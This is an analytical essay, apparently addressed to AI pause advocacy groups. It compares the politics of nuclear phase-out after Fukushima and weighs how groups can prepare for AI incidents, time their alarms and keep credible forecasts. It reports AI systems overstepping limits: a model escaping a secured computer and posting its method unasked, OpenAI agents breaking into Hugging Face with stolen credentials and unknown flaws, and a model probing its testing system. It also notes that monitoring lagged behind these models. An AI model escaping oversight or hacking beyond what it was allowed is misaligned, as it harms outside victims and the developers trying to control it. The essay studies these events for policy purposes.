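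The researchers next checked which of the most prominent politicians and officials began to say that Fukushima had changed the conditions for nuclear power. In Germany, all ten of the politicians they examined who had supported longer reactor lifetimes said so, and the change spread through the governing parties within three days of Merkel's announcement. Of the ten most prominent people in the Japanese debate, only Kan said so. In Canada, no central figure left the pro-nuclear side. Rinscheid and colleagues think Merkel could change her position because a strong opposition had kept an alternative available for decades. She had also supported the extension only reluctantly and already shared some positions with its opponents.

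According to the same study, Merkel started the political shift that came immediately after the accident, and her colleagues followed. The opponents did not drive it. But the researchers excluded statements by private individuals, including demonstrators, so their data can't show what the protests contributed. They also used only one newspaper per country. For Japan they chose the English edition of the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, which they considered moderate. The paper has long supported nuclear power, and its postwar owner was the first head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, so Japanese opponents may have been more numerous than this sample suggests.

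*Comparing electricity transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2017) follows Germany and Japan from 1970 and explains their divergence by electricity demand, fuel supplies and industrial interests, rather than by the anti-nuclear movement. Germany had abundant coal, and its demand for electricity stopped growing in the 1990s. It connected no new reactors in that decade, so manufacturers looked for other business, and Siemens sold its reactor division in 2001. Japan had rising demand and almost no coal of its own. It built 15 reactors in the 1990s and five more in the 2000s, and by 2010 its nuclear industry employed about 80,000 people. In this account, the German phase-out of 2002 was a victory for coal and wind power, represented by the Social Democrats and the Greens respectively, over a nuclear industry that had already weakened.

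Cherp and colleagues deliberately left social movements and public opinion out of their analysis, so their results cannot show that these were unimportant. The results do count against explaining the difference by movement strength alone, because local protests in Japan had prevented the siting of more than half of the country's planned reactors. Cherp and colleagues know of only one comparative study of the stories people told about nuclear power, by Lukas Hermwille (2016), which they consider very general. It covers the period after the accident, when, they note, anti-nuclear feeling was similarly strong in Germany and Japan.

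Germany may not have changed more than Japan. The reactors it closed in 2011 were all due to close at about that time under the 2002 schedule. Measured against the plans of 2010, Germany gave up 84 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year by 2030, while Japan gave up about 300. Japan abandoned an enormous planned expansion, whereas Germany canceled a months-old extension of its reactors' operating lives. The usual account, in which Germany changed and Japan did not, is correct about the decision to end nuclear power but misleading about how much each country gave up.

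Other researchers emphasize history. *The politics of phase-out* (Schreurs 2012) traces the decision to earlier choices in favor of renewable electricity and energy efficiency. Schreurs had been a member of the Ethics Commission, so she knew the process well but was not a detached observer. *German exceptionalism* (Jahn and Korolczuk 2012) gives another historical account. Rinscheid and colleagues object that such explanations make the reversal look inevitable and leave out the people who had to bring it about.

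The widest comparison, *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018), comes closest to the campaigners' own view. It covers 12 democracies for two years after the accident, using news agency reports, opinion surveys, parliamentary records and editorials. It suggests that an event is more likely to set off intense protest when campaigners can link it to an existing debate and already have organizations to draw on. Protest is more likely to change policy when the public agrees with it and major political allies support it. Germany met all of these conditions. However, the paper derives these statements from the same 12 countries and presents them as hypotheses for others to test.

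### Did Merkel act to save votes?

The timing makes an electoral motive plausible. Merkel announced the moratorium 13 days before the state election in Baden-Württemberg, where the premier, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent supporter of nuclear power. According to leaked minutes, her economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told business leaders on the day of the announcement that the coming state elections were putting pressure on politicians and that decisions were not always rational. The industry federation that wrote the minutes said it had misreported him.

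Meyer and Schoen (2015) used several surveys and simulations to test what the government could have gained by changing its policy. They expected the change to prevent losses but not to win new votes. Voters became more skeptical of nuclear power after the accident, especially supporters of the governing parties, who were also especially eager to believe that the government's change was credible. So Merkel had a good electoral reason to act, even though her party lost the state. That does not prove it was her main reason, and Rinscheid and colleagues think nobody can establish her true motives.

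A desire to get through one state election would explain why Merkel imposed the moratorium better than why she later made the closures permanent by law. The moratorium was due to end in June, and after the election on March 27 she could have let the old reactors restart, perhaps with some new safety requirements. She may have made the closures permanent with the 2013 federal election in mind, or because the accident had changed her view of the risk, or both.

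The protests right after the accident are more likely to have influenced this second stage. The first vigils took place a few hours after Merkel announced the moratorium, so they cannot have caused it. She may have noticed the human chain two days earlier, and she certainly knew how large the demonstrations of 2010 had been. The marches of March 26 and April 25 came while the government was deciding what to do when the three-month moratorium ended. If the movement's ability to organize quickly made a difference, it probably did so by making it harder for her to return to her earlier policy.

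Electoral fear and preparation are also largely compatible explanations. An accident in Japan threatened Merkel's votes because most Germans already disliked her nuclear policy and had a credible party to switch to. The anti-nuclear movement had helped to create that party and had spent decades arguing against nuclear power. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 also influenced opinion. According to *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power*, it almost completely reversed German opinion on nuclear power, while French policy stayed the same. In Japan in 2012, public hostility was at least as strong, but the parties opposed to nuclear power were new or divided, and the Liberal Democrats could win without its opponents' votes.

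This supports a modest version of the claim that preparation decided the outcome. The old law, the Green Party and a skeptical public made it politically easy for Merkel to change course and hard not to. These conditions took nine to 35 years to build. The evidence that the recent preparations mattered, such as the offices, mailing lists and booked trains, is much weaker. They can explain the size of the protests, but that doesn't show that smaller protests would have failed.

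### What a handful of countries can establish

Four countries are too few to separate the effects of the eight conditions in the table, especially since nearly all of the conditions favored change in Germany. Researchers also picked Germany because it had changed course, which makes anything unusual about it look important. Still, the comparison shows that direct harm was not enough to end nuclear power, since Japan suffered the accident and kept its reactors. Large protests and a hostile public were not enough either, because Japan had both in 2012. A strong national movement was not always necessary, since Italy stopped its nuclear program after a small party collected signatures for a vote that happened to fall three months after the accident.

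Belgium is a useful comparison because it had only some of Germany's advantages. It had passed a phase-out law in 2003, but it had nothing like the German protests. In 2009 its government agreed to postpone the first closures by ten years. In October 2011, after the accident, the parties forming a new government went back to the 2003 law, but they soon began making exceptions, and parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025. This suggests that having a law already in place can make politicians more likely to return to a phase-out after an accident, even without large protests, but that they may not keep to it for long without them. Germany's law lasted until its last reactor closed, but that took 12 years and the support of four successive governments.

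## Choosing which incidents to prepare for and when to act

German anti-nuclear campaigners had one kind of accident to prepare for, and after Chernobyl few people needed to be told why a meltdown abroad was relevant to a reactor near them. But an AI incident could be an epidemic, a blackout or a test that goes wrong inside a company. Each would call for different experts, a different explanation and perhaps a different demand. A small group can't prepare well for all of them, so it makes sense to choose one to three.

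### Sorting incidents

Groups usually start by sorting possible incidents by cause. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In an accident, a system fails and does damage that nobody intended. In a loss of control, a system acts in ways its developers did not authorize, and they cannot readily stop it or do not know it is happening. The cause affects who gets the blame. After misuse, the public blames the criminal, and the company can promise better filters. After an accident, the company can promise better testing. Loss of control is most relevant to the pause groups' claim that companies are building systems they cannot govern.

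Some events fit two categories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, which looks like a loss of control. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering and thinks that talk of "rogue" models helps it avoid responsibility. Both descriptions could be right, since poor engineering is one way to lose control of a system. A group that plans for an AI escape should expect this argument.

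A group should also consider how visible the harm would be. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States. Six years earlier, hackers had cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was more technically impressive but drew little lasting attention outside the security community. The group should also consider whether the evidence shows that an AI system was responsible, and whose system it was, as well as how closely the event resembles the danger the group warns about.

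Few incidents meet all of these criteria. Criminals and governments already use AI for hacking, so a damaging case of misuse is likely, but it would be weak evidence of whether developers can control their systems. An AI system escaping during testing would be much stronger evidence, but it may not hurt anyone.

### Published criteria for a warning shot that works

AI safety researchers who favor a halt to frontier development have published a longer checklist. In their view, an event has to be likely, and early enough that governments can still act on it. It also has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result. There also has to be a workable policy, and advocates in a position to promote it.

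The researchers tried the checklist on several scenarios. A pandemic caused with the help of AI would be vivid and sudden, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that AI had helped design a virus would be even harder than tracing its origin. An attack on critical infrastructure would be easier to attribute, but the public might be angry at the foreign government behind it instead. The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

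Turning people against AI development is probably the hardest condition to meet, because people can also use each incident to argue for more AI. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within a week of OpenAI's admission, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyberdefense. Many of the same companies had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download. Many AI safety advocates drew the opposite lesson and worried about what such models would do once they caught up with the most advanced models.

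The attribution condition requires only that people believe AI was responsible. A group should set itself a higher standard, because an investigation may find otherwise.

### Norman's five conditions for an international agreement

Pause groups ultimately want an agreement between countries, which is harder to get than a national law. Ben Norman, who writes on AI governance, compared past crises and found that five conditions made agreements more likely: an existing, trusted institution with relevant expertise, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, aligned government interests, and a ready solution.

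Chernobyl met all five. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months countries had negotiated two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, because the harm stayed in the United States and American regulators could fix the failings themselves. COVID-19 reached every country, but governments quarreled over its origin and put their own populations first. Their pandemic agreement of 2025 took more than three years to negotiate, does not include the United States, and has no direct means of enforcement.

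These are a few well-known cases, and Norman offers the conditions as a rough guide, not a predictive model. Fukushima had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, a clear cause, and the same agency available, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan.

The Chernobyl conventions are also a weak precedent for a pause, because they dealt with reporting accidents and helping afterwards and did not limit reactors. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is closer to what pause groups want. Chemists had published a warning about these chemicals in 1974. When scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency or the substitutes. The July 2026 attack did have a clear source,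 but the company responsible and its main victim were both American.

### Three incidents that drew little response

In the nine months before the July attack, at least three other events might have served as warning shots. The first was a hacking campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Anthropic's model Claude to target about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work.

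The campaign made front pages in November 2025. But the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written the following August, objects that Washington's biggest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Some security experts doubted the story, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

The second event did far more harm. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that a small group used Claude and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) puts the theft at 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data. The group also stole records of domestic violence victims. Gambit Security, which published the findings, said they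 should serve as a "wake-up call".

The third appeared in April 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the testing of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher had told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* omits that the researcher had asked for the escape. The press covered the episode, although the essay says it was buried in the document's 244 pages. Futurism repeated the detail that the researcher had learned of the escape from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. Officials noticed the model too, but they were worried about its hacking ability. According to Bennett's *Claude Mythos Preview*, US regulators held an emergency meeting with the heads of large banks.

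| | Chinese campaign | Mexican breaches | Mythos escape | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Misuse | Misuse | Instructed test, then unrequested posting | Loss of control or accident |
| **Visible harm** | A handful of intrusions | Mass theft of personal data | None known | One company breached, little harm to the public |
| **Attribution to AI** | Claimed by the developer, doubted by some experts | Strong, from a security firm | Certain | Certain after five days |
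| **Closeness to loss of control** | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| **Announced by** | Anthropic | Gambit Security | Anthropic | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

### Why the July incident broke through

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July attack made a good story and, just as important, that companies with authority said it mattered. Anthropic never said that about the Mexican breaches.

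Two companies announced the same attack, which allows a rough check of the theory about the announcer. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) already called it one of the first documented cases of its kind, but OpenAI's admission on July 21 set off much louder coverage. The writer Cal Newport quotes the Wall Street Journal, which called the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", and The Hill, which reported that Washington was on high alert.

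The difference fits the theory, but OpenAI also supplied new facts. Readers who could previously assume that a criminal was using somebody's AI now learned that a leading company had lost track of its own models during a test. The same facts might have caused nearly as much alarm if a less famous company had disclosed them.

How a company presents an incident explains less of the attention it gets. OpenAI (2026) titled its statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called "innocuous" (Toner, 2026). The text did describe the incident as "unprecedented", and national media mostly followed the company's framing, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But Anthropic had published a separate report on the Chinese campaign, in similar language, and interest faded within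 weeks. The email in the park was a good story, and that wasn't sufficient either.

The severity of the harm clearly didn't determine how much attention each incident got in Washington. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the breach had hit another AI company and not ordinary people. The Mexican hackers had hit ordinary people, but not Americans, which may be why their attack drew so little attention there.

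The July attack had an outside victim and no human attacker to blame. The Chinese and Mexican cases had human attackers, and the Mythos escape had no comparable victim. Timing may also have helped. In June, the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts, so officials were already worried about frontier AI. After the attack, Anthropic found three similar incidents in its own records, and Meta disclosed another on August 6. These incidents made the July attack harder to dismiss as a fluke, much as a second air crash had done for the first in Kingdon's interviews.

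Four incidents are too few to show which of these explanations is right. A group can still easily act on the explanation about who announces an incident. If only a small security firm has reported an incident, the group can ask a respected institution to draw attention to it.

### Picking one to three

For a pause group, the obvious first choice is an incident in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and harms someone outside the company. Such incidents have happened several times and are close to what the group warns about, and the developer's records can establish what the system did. The main weakness is that the harm may be small.

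A sensible second choice would be an attack on a public service by hackers who rely heavily on AI, because it is likely and people would feel the effects. It suits a policy institute that wants stricter security rules better than it suits a pause group, which would have to explain why the answer is to stop developing AI instead of defending the service better.

A third plan could cover events where AI's role is uncertain, such as an epidemic. For these, a group might prepare only a list of the evidence it would need before blaming AI and the experts who could assess it. In July 2026, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and early accounts did not establish whether AI was involved. A group with such a list would have known what evidence to look for and which experts to consult.

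These choices are for internal planning. Elmore warns that people mistake scenarios for predictions, which is a good reason not to publish the choices as a forecast.

### Crying wolf or waiting too long

After an incident, a group has to decide how much to claim before the facts are known. If it raises the alarm over every odd test result, or gets a big event wrong, journalists and officials may stop listening, but if it waits for certainty, others will already have explained the event. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the world's reaction to the warning signs so far as closer to "no response" than to a bad response, which is an argument for speaking early.

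A simple calculation can make the choice less arbitrary. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a justified alarm gains a group one unit of influence, that an overclaim costs it three, and that silence gains and costs nothing. If the probability that the account will hold is *p*, speaking is worthwhile when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3, or *p* > 0.75.

The group should therefore speak only when it is more than 75 percent confident. At 60 percent it would lose 0.6 units on average, and at 90 percent it would gain 0.6. If an overclaim did only as much harm as a justified alarm did good, the threshold would be 50 percent.

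A group usually loses something by staying silent when an alarm would have been justified. If that loss is also one unit, the threshold falls to 60 percent. The three-to-one ratio is a guess too, although research on false alarms and credibility can help a group make a better one.

The rule works best when applied to each claim separately. On July 17, a group could have been confident that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, because the company said so. The group could not have known whose agent it was or whether a person had ordered the attack. Five days later both points were clear, but early reports still had the agents' purpose wrong. A group that said only that OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked another company would have had nothing to correct.

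Others went further, including a policy advocate who saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages and a blogger who credited them with founding civilizations. Higgins (2026), who collected these examples in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, is right that such claims went beyond the evidence, but overstates the case by denying that the agents were hacking at all. By OpenAI's own account, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. It is less clear how good OpenAI's safeguards were, because METR's investigation did not cover them.

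### Habituation

Even accurate alarms may lose their effect when repeated. By October 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) was describing "one alarming announcement after another" from AI companies. People who hear about an AI escape every few weeks may start to see escapes as normal and not be surprised by a somewhat worse one. AI safety writers call this "frog boiling", after the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

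The best evidence comes from research on climate change. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people saw either a curve of rising temperatures or a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. The yes-or-no record produced a greater sense of urgency. The experiments measured people's impressions, not their political behavior, and the effect may not be as large for AI.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed replacing the steady stream of worrying test results with a prominent summary every six months, ideally from the network of government AI security institutes. They have also proposed reporting whether AI has crossed a line that anyone can understand. A group could ask, for example, whether an AI system has ever broken into an outside organization without instructions. No such case was publicly known in 2025, but at least one has been since July 2026.

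Responding when a system first crosses a set line and summarising incidents every six months both have drawbacks. Each line can be crossed for the first time only once, so a group needs several, and it has to publish them beforehand or critics will suspect that it chose them to fit the event. A six-monthly summary would have been too slow in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed hacking by their models in little more than two weeks. A group could save minor cases for the summary and respond at once when a system crosses a published line. It could then use the minor cases to show that a major incident was part of a pattern.

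## Putting warnings on record before an incident

A group that publishes a threshold it expects AI to cross is in effect making a forecast. If AI then crosses it, the group may hope that people will take its next warning more seriously. People who correctly warned of earlier disasters did not always gain credibility. A few later helped investigate the disaster, others lost their careers over it, and after COVID-19 some had to deny having planned the pandemic.

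### Warnings about Japan's reactors

In 1997 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi coined the word *genpatsu-shinsai* for a disaster in which an earthquake causes a nuclear accident and the radiation then hampers rescue work. He was particularly worried about the Hamaoka plant, southwest of Tokyo. Haruki Madarame, who headed Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission when Fukushima melted down, once dismissed him as "a nobody in nuclear engineering", according to Beyond Nuclear (2011). In 2006 Ishibashi resigned from a government panel on earthquake standards for reactors because he thought its new rules were too weak.

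After the accident, the Japanese parliament appointed him to its inquiry, the first independent commission it had ever set up. The commission's report, NAIIC (2012), lists nine members besides the chairman, including Mitsuhiko Tanaka, an engineer who had confessed years earlier to helping hide a defect in a reactor vessel at Fukushima Daiichi. The commission gave both men a platform, but only for about six months, and it had no power to close a reactor.

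Ishibashi was right about how such an accident would happen, but he had named a different plant. He had also been influential long before Fukushima. In 1976 he warned that a great earthquake could strike the Tokai region, and parliament passed an earthquake law two years later, though the earthquake had still not come by 2011.

Jinzaburo Takagi was a nuclear chemist who worked in the industry before he became an associate professor, according to *A Tribute to Dr. Jinzaburo Takagi* from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC). He turned to activism in 1975 and founded the center, as Right Livelihood's *Jinzaburo Takagi* recounts. He died in 2000, just after writing *Why There Will Be Another Nuclear Disaster*, which many people read after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to MDWiki's *Jinzaburo Takagi*. His center, still operating after the accident, benefited when the government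 put one of its directors, Hideyuki Ban, on a panel that was rethinking energy policy. The Liberal Democrats left him off the panel's successor once they were back in power.

The most precise warning came from a government committee. In 2002 a panel led by the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki estimated a 20 percent chance of a major tsunami earthquake along the Japan Trench within 30 years. In 2008 the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated what such an earthquake would mean for the plant, and postponed building defenses. Shimazaki became one of the heads of the new nuclear regulator in 2012. After he left, he warned that another plant, Oi, might face stronger shaking than its owner assumed, but the regulator rejected his warning, according to news reports collected by the University of Chicago. Although the 2002 forecast was precise and largely correct, it did not settle who was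 to blame. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, because the real tsunami was so much larger than forecast that a seawall built for the predicted one would probably have failed.

### Born, Boisjoly and van Heerden

Brooksley Born chaired the US agency that regulates futures markets. In a paper published in May 1998, she asked whether derivatives that banks traded privately needed more oversight. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.) The treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Born told Congress that this was the kind of danger she had in mind, and Congress responded by barring her agency from making new rules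 on the subject for six months.

The first incident that fit her warning did not help her. She left office in 1999, and a law passed the next year exempted most of these contracts from regulation. Her reputation recovered only after the second incident, the financial crisis of 2008, which came nine years after she left office. In 2009 she won a Profile in Courage award and joined the commission investigating the crisis, and in 2010 Congress brought much of the market under regulation.

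Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he wrote in a memo that a failure of the rubber seals in the boosters could cost lives. On January 27, 1986, he and his colleagues argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning, because cold made the seals less reliable. They recommended waiting for at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly gave his documents to the presidential commission and testified before it. Colleagues shunned him afterwards, and within months he went on medical leave and never returned. He later won an award for scientific freedom and lectured on engineering ethics. Allan McDonald, who had also opposed the launch and testified, lost his position. After members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, the company put him in charge of redesigning the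 boosters.

Ivor van Heerden, deputy director of Louisiana State University's hurricane center, had warned for years that a storm could flood New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005, the state asked him to lead an investigation of the levees. His team blamed faulty design by the Army Corps of Engineers. University officials, who worried about federal research money, tried to stop him from talking to reporters, and in 2009 they told him they would not renew his contract. He sued and settled for $435,000.

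Van Heerden lost his job because of what he said after the flood, and much the same happened to Boisjoly. Their evidence implicated an employer, or an agency that the employer depended on. An advocacy group can't easily protect someone inside an AI company from such retaliation, but it can keep a record in its own name and find allies in the legislature, like those who protected McDonald.

These cases are also famous, while people who warned of disasters that never came are mostly forgotten. The cases show what can happen to someone who was right, but not how often confident warnings come true.

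### Accused of planning a pandemic

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201, an exercise in New York, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Officials and executives had to respond to a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people. When a real coronavirus appeared in China weeks later, people online claimed that the organizers had predicted or even planned it. In January 2020 the center had to explain that its exercise was not a forecast. The center kept its standing with the government, however, and its director, Tom Inglesby, later advised the White House on COVID-19.

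Peter Daszak fared worse. His organization, EcoHealth Alliance, had warned about bat coronaviruses for years and had also passed US government money to a laboratory in Wuhan that studied them. In 2021 he joined the World Health Organization's mission to investigate the origin of COVID-19, and critics objected to his conflict of interest. In January 2025 the US health department barred him and EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, citing failures to oversee and report on the research. Nobody has shown that this research caused the pandemic.

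The rumor about Event 201 had no basis, but Daszak had a real connection to the hazard he warned about. Many AI safety groups are in a position closer to Daszak's, since they employ former AI company staff or take money from people who invested in the companies. If a group discloses these ties before an incident, a journalist can't reveal them afterwards.

### What research says about warnings and trust

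*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats a warning of armed conflict as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of who gives it, what it says or who receives it. A warning is more likely to succeed if officials already trust the source and if it includes something they can do. The book also cautions against hindsight, because investigators can find the warning that came true, but officials received it alongside many others. This fits the Japanese case, in which a campaigner, several scientists and a government panel were all warning about different dangers to the same industry.

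The best-known evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornadoes in the United States. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared areas with different false-alarm rates from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal. People there were presumably slower to take shelter, but the data covered casualties, not behavior.

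Surveys of behavior suggest that false alarms do less harm. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where roughly three quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. Respondents did not know how accurate their local warnings were, and the actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether they took shelter. The previous section's guess that an overclaim loses three times what a justified alarm gains may therefore be too high for the general public, though journalists and legislative staff keep better track of who was wrong.

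In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

Correctly forecasting one extreme event may even be a sign of poor judgment. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. They tended to make bold predictions all the time, some of which were bound to come true. A skeptical official could reasonably suspect the same of someone who has predicted an AI disaster every year.

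Weather forecasters issue so many warnings that anyone can check their record, but a campaign group may have only one or two predictions tested in a decade. The research therefore doesn't show how much trust a group would gain from being right once.

### What makes a warning count

A simple model shows why the content of the warning matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a group is reliable. The group makes a forecast of a kind that reliable groups get right 60 percent of the time and other groups 20 percent. If it comes true, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the group is reliable:

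(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.43

The audience's estimate rises from 20 to 43 percent, which is a big gain, but most of the doubt remains. A second successful forecast of the same kind would raise it to 69 percent. If the first forecast had failed, the estimate would have fallen to 11 percent.

If the group had warned only that AI would cause serious problems unless someone acted, almost any outcome would fit. Reliable and unreliable groups would be equally likely to seem right, so the estimate would stay at 20 percent.

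Including a date and a mechanism in a forecast makes it harder to be right by luck. The forecast "An AI agent will break into another company's servers during a test before 2028" could turn out wrong in several ways. A stated probability lets people judge the group over many forecasts, and it protects the group somewhat when an event it called unlikely happens. One drawback is that audiences tend to think a forecaster who says 70 percent is more accurate than one who says 30. Naming a remedy doesn't help anyone score the forecast, but it gives officials something to do if they are convinced. Boisjoly's team named a temperature, while Born's paper mostly asked questions, so her opponents could argue about her right to ask them.

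The record also has to be complete. A group that makes ten separate forecasts, each with the chances above, and later advertises a single success has proved very little, because even an unreliable group would get at least one right 89 percent of the time. An audience that knew this would raise its estimate that the group is reliable only from 20 to about 22 percent. A group should therefore keep all its forecasts on one dated page, mark the failures, and have an outside archive save copies to show that the forecasts weren't changed later. It can still keep its planning scenarios private, because they aren't forecasts, and an improbable scenario may still be worth preparing for.

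### Which forecasts resembled the July 2026 incident

The forecasts that came closest to this standard were on prediction websites. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) covered access outside an AI's designated environment. Its 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 10, 2028, almost exactly two years after the attack on Hugging Face peaked. They saw only a one-in-four chance of this happening before January 30, 2027. On Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, traders put the chance of such a break-in before 2033 at 88 percent. Forecasters mostly expected the event, but later than it happened. The forecasts included no remedy, and no organization could take credit for them.

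*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published that April, predicted the mechanism more accurately. Its forecasters included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* summarizes the argument, early chatbots mainly imitated human text, but companies would go on to train AI agents on tasks such as coding and hacking, and the agents would learn to pursue success in ways nobody intended. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and co-wrote the scenario, calls the July attack a "textbook-perfect example" of this. He was judging his own forecast, but the match is a fair one.

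*AI 2027* is still hard to score, because it is one story with two endings, presented as one of many possible futures. Its title also caused confusion. A note added later explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were later. When Kokotajlo revised his dates, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that a "Leading AI Doomsayer" was rethinking the end of humanity. Readers had remembered the date rather than the mechanism, and an incident that fit the mechanism followed six months later.

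Other warnings were less specific. Toner recalls telling a Senate committee in September 2024 that companies were trying to build machines that could outmaneuver any human and did not know if they could steer them. That warning was about the whole effort to build such machines, and the July attack supports it only in part. Her article after the attack was more concrete, proposing regular tests of the best models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, as well as before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, had run exercises in April and June 2025 about losing control of an AI at a leading company. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring lagged well behind what the models could do. OpenAI later took days to notice what its agents were doing.

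Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that published tests had shown models capable of such an attack, though the details would have been hard to predict. It cites a case in which Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, and the model then tried to get into the testing system. Epoch made the argument the day after OpenAI's admission, when it was easier to see which results had mattered, but the tests were older.

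The warnings most like Boisjoly's came from inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives to say nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. The emails were dated and included a mechanism for failure and an implied remedy, but the public learned of them only at the end of September. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company had also failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

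### Vindicated, discounted or suspected

Some readers did trust the warners more. Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, reasoned that the escape was exactly what "doomers" had predicted, so their other predictions were now more likely to be true. This Bayesian argument is partly right. A correct forecast that an AI would escape a test is some evidence that the forecaster understands AI, but the claim that AI will kill everyone is much larger and needs evidence of its own. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had read such warnings for years and found them intellectually convincing, but did little about them until the attack made the danger feel real.

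Much of the credit for warning of the incident went to no one by name. Fortune wrote that AI safety researchers and policy analysts had been warning of such an incident for years. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* congratulated Yudkowsky by name, but for his early support of a pause rather than for a forecast. The same post reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander found that reaction baffling, since Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected such an incident.

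Others accepted that the warnings had been right about the event but still discounted them. The economist Tyler Cowen took some reassurance from how little damage the attack did. Astral Codex Ten replied that light rain at the edge of a hurricane is no guide to conditions at its center. Both sides could cite the attack because few of the warnings had specified how much harm a first escape would do.

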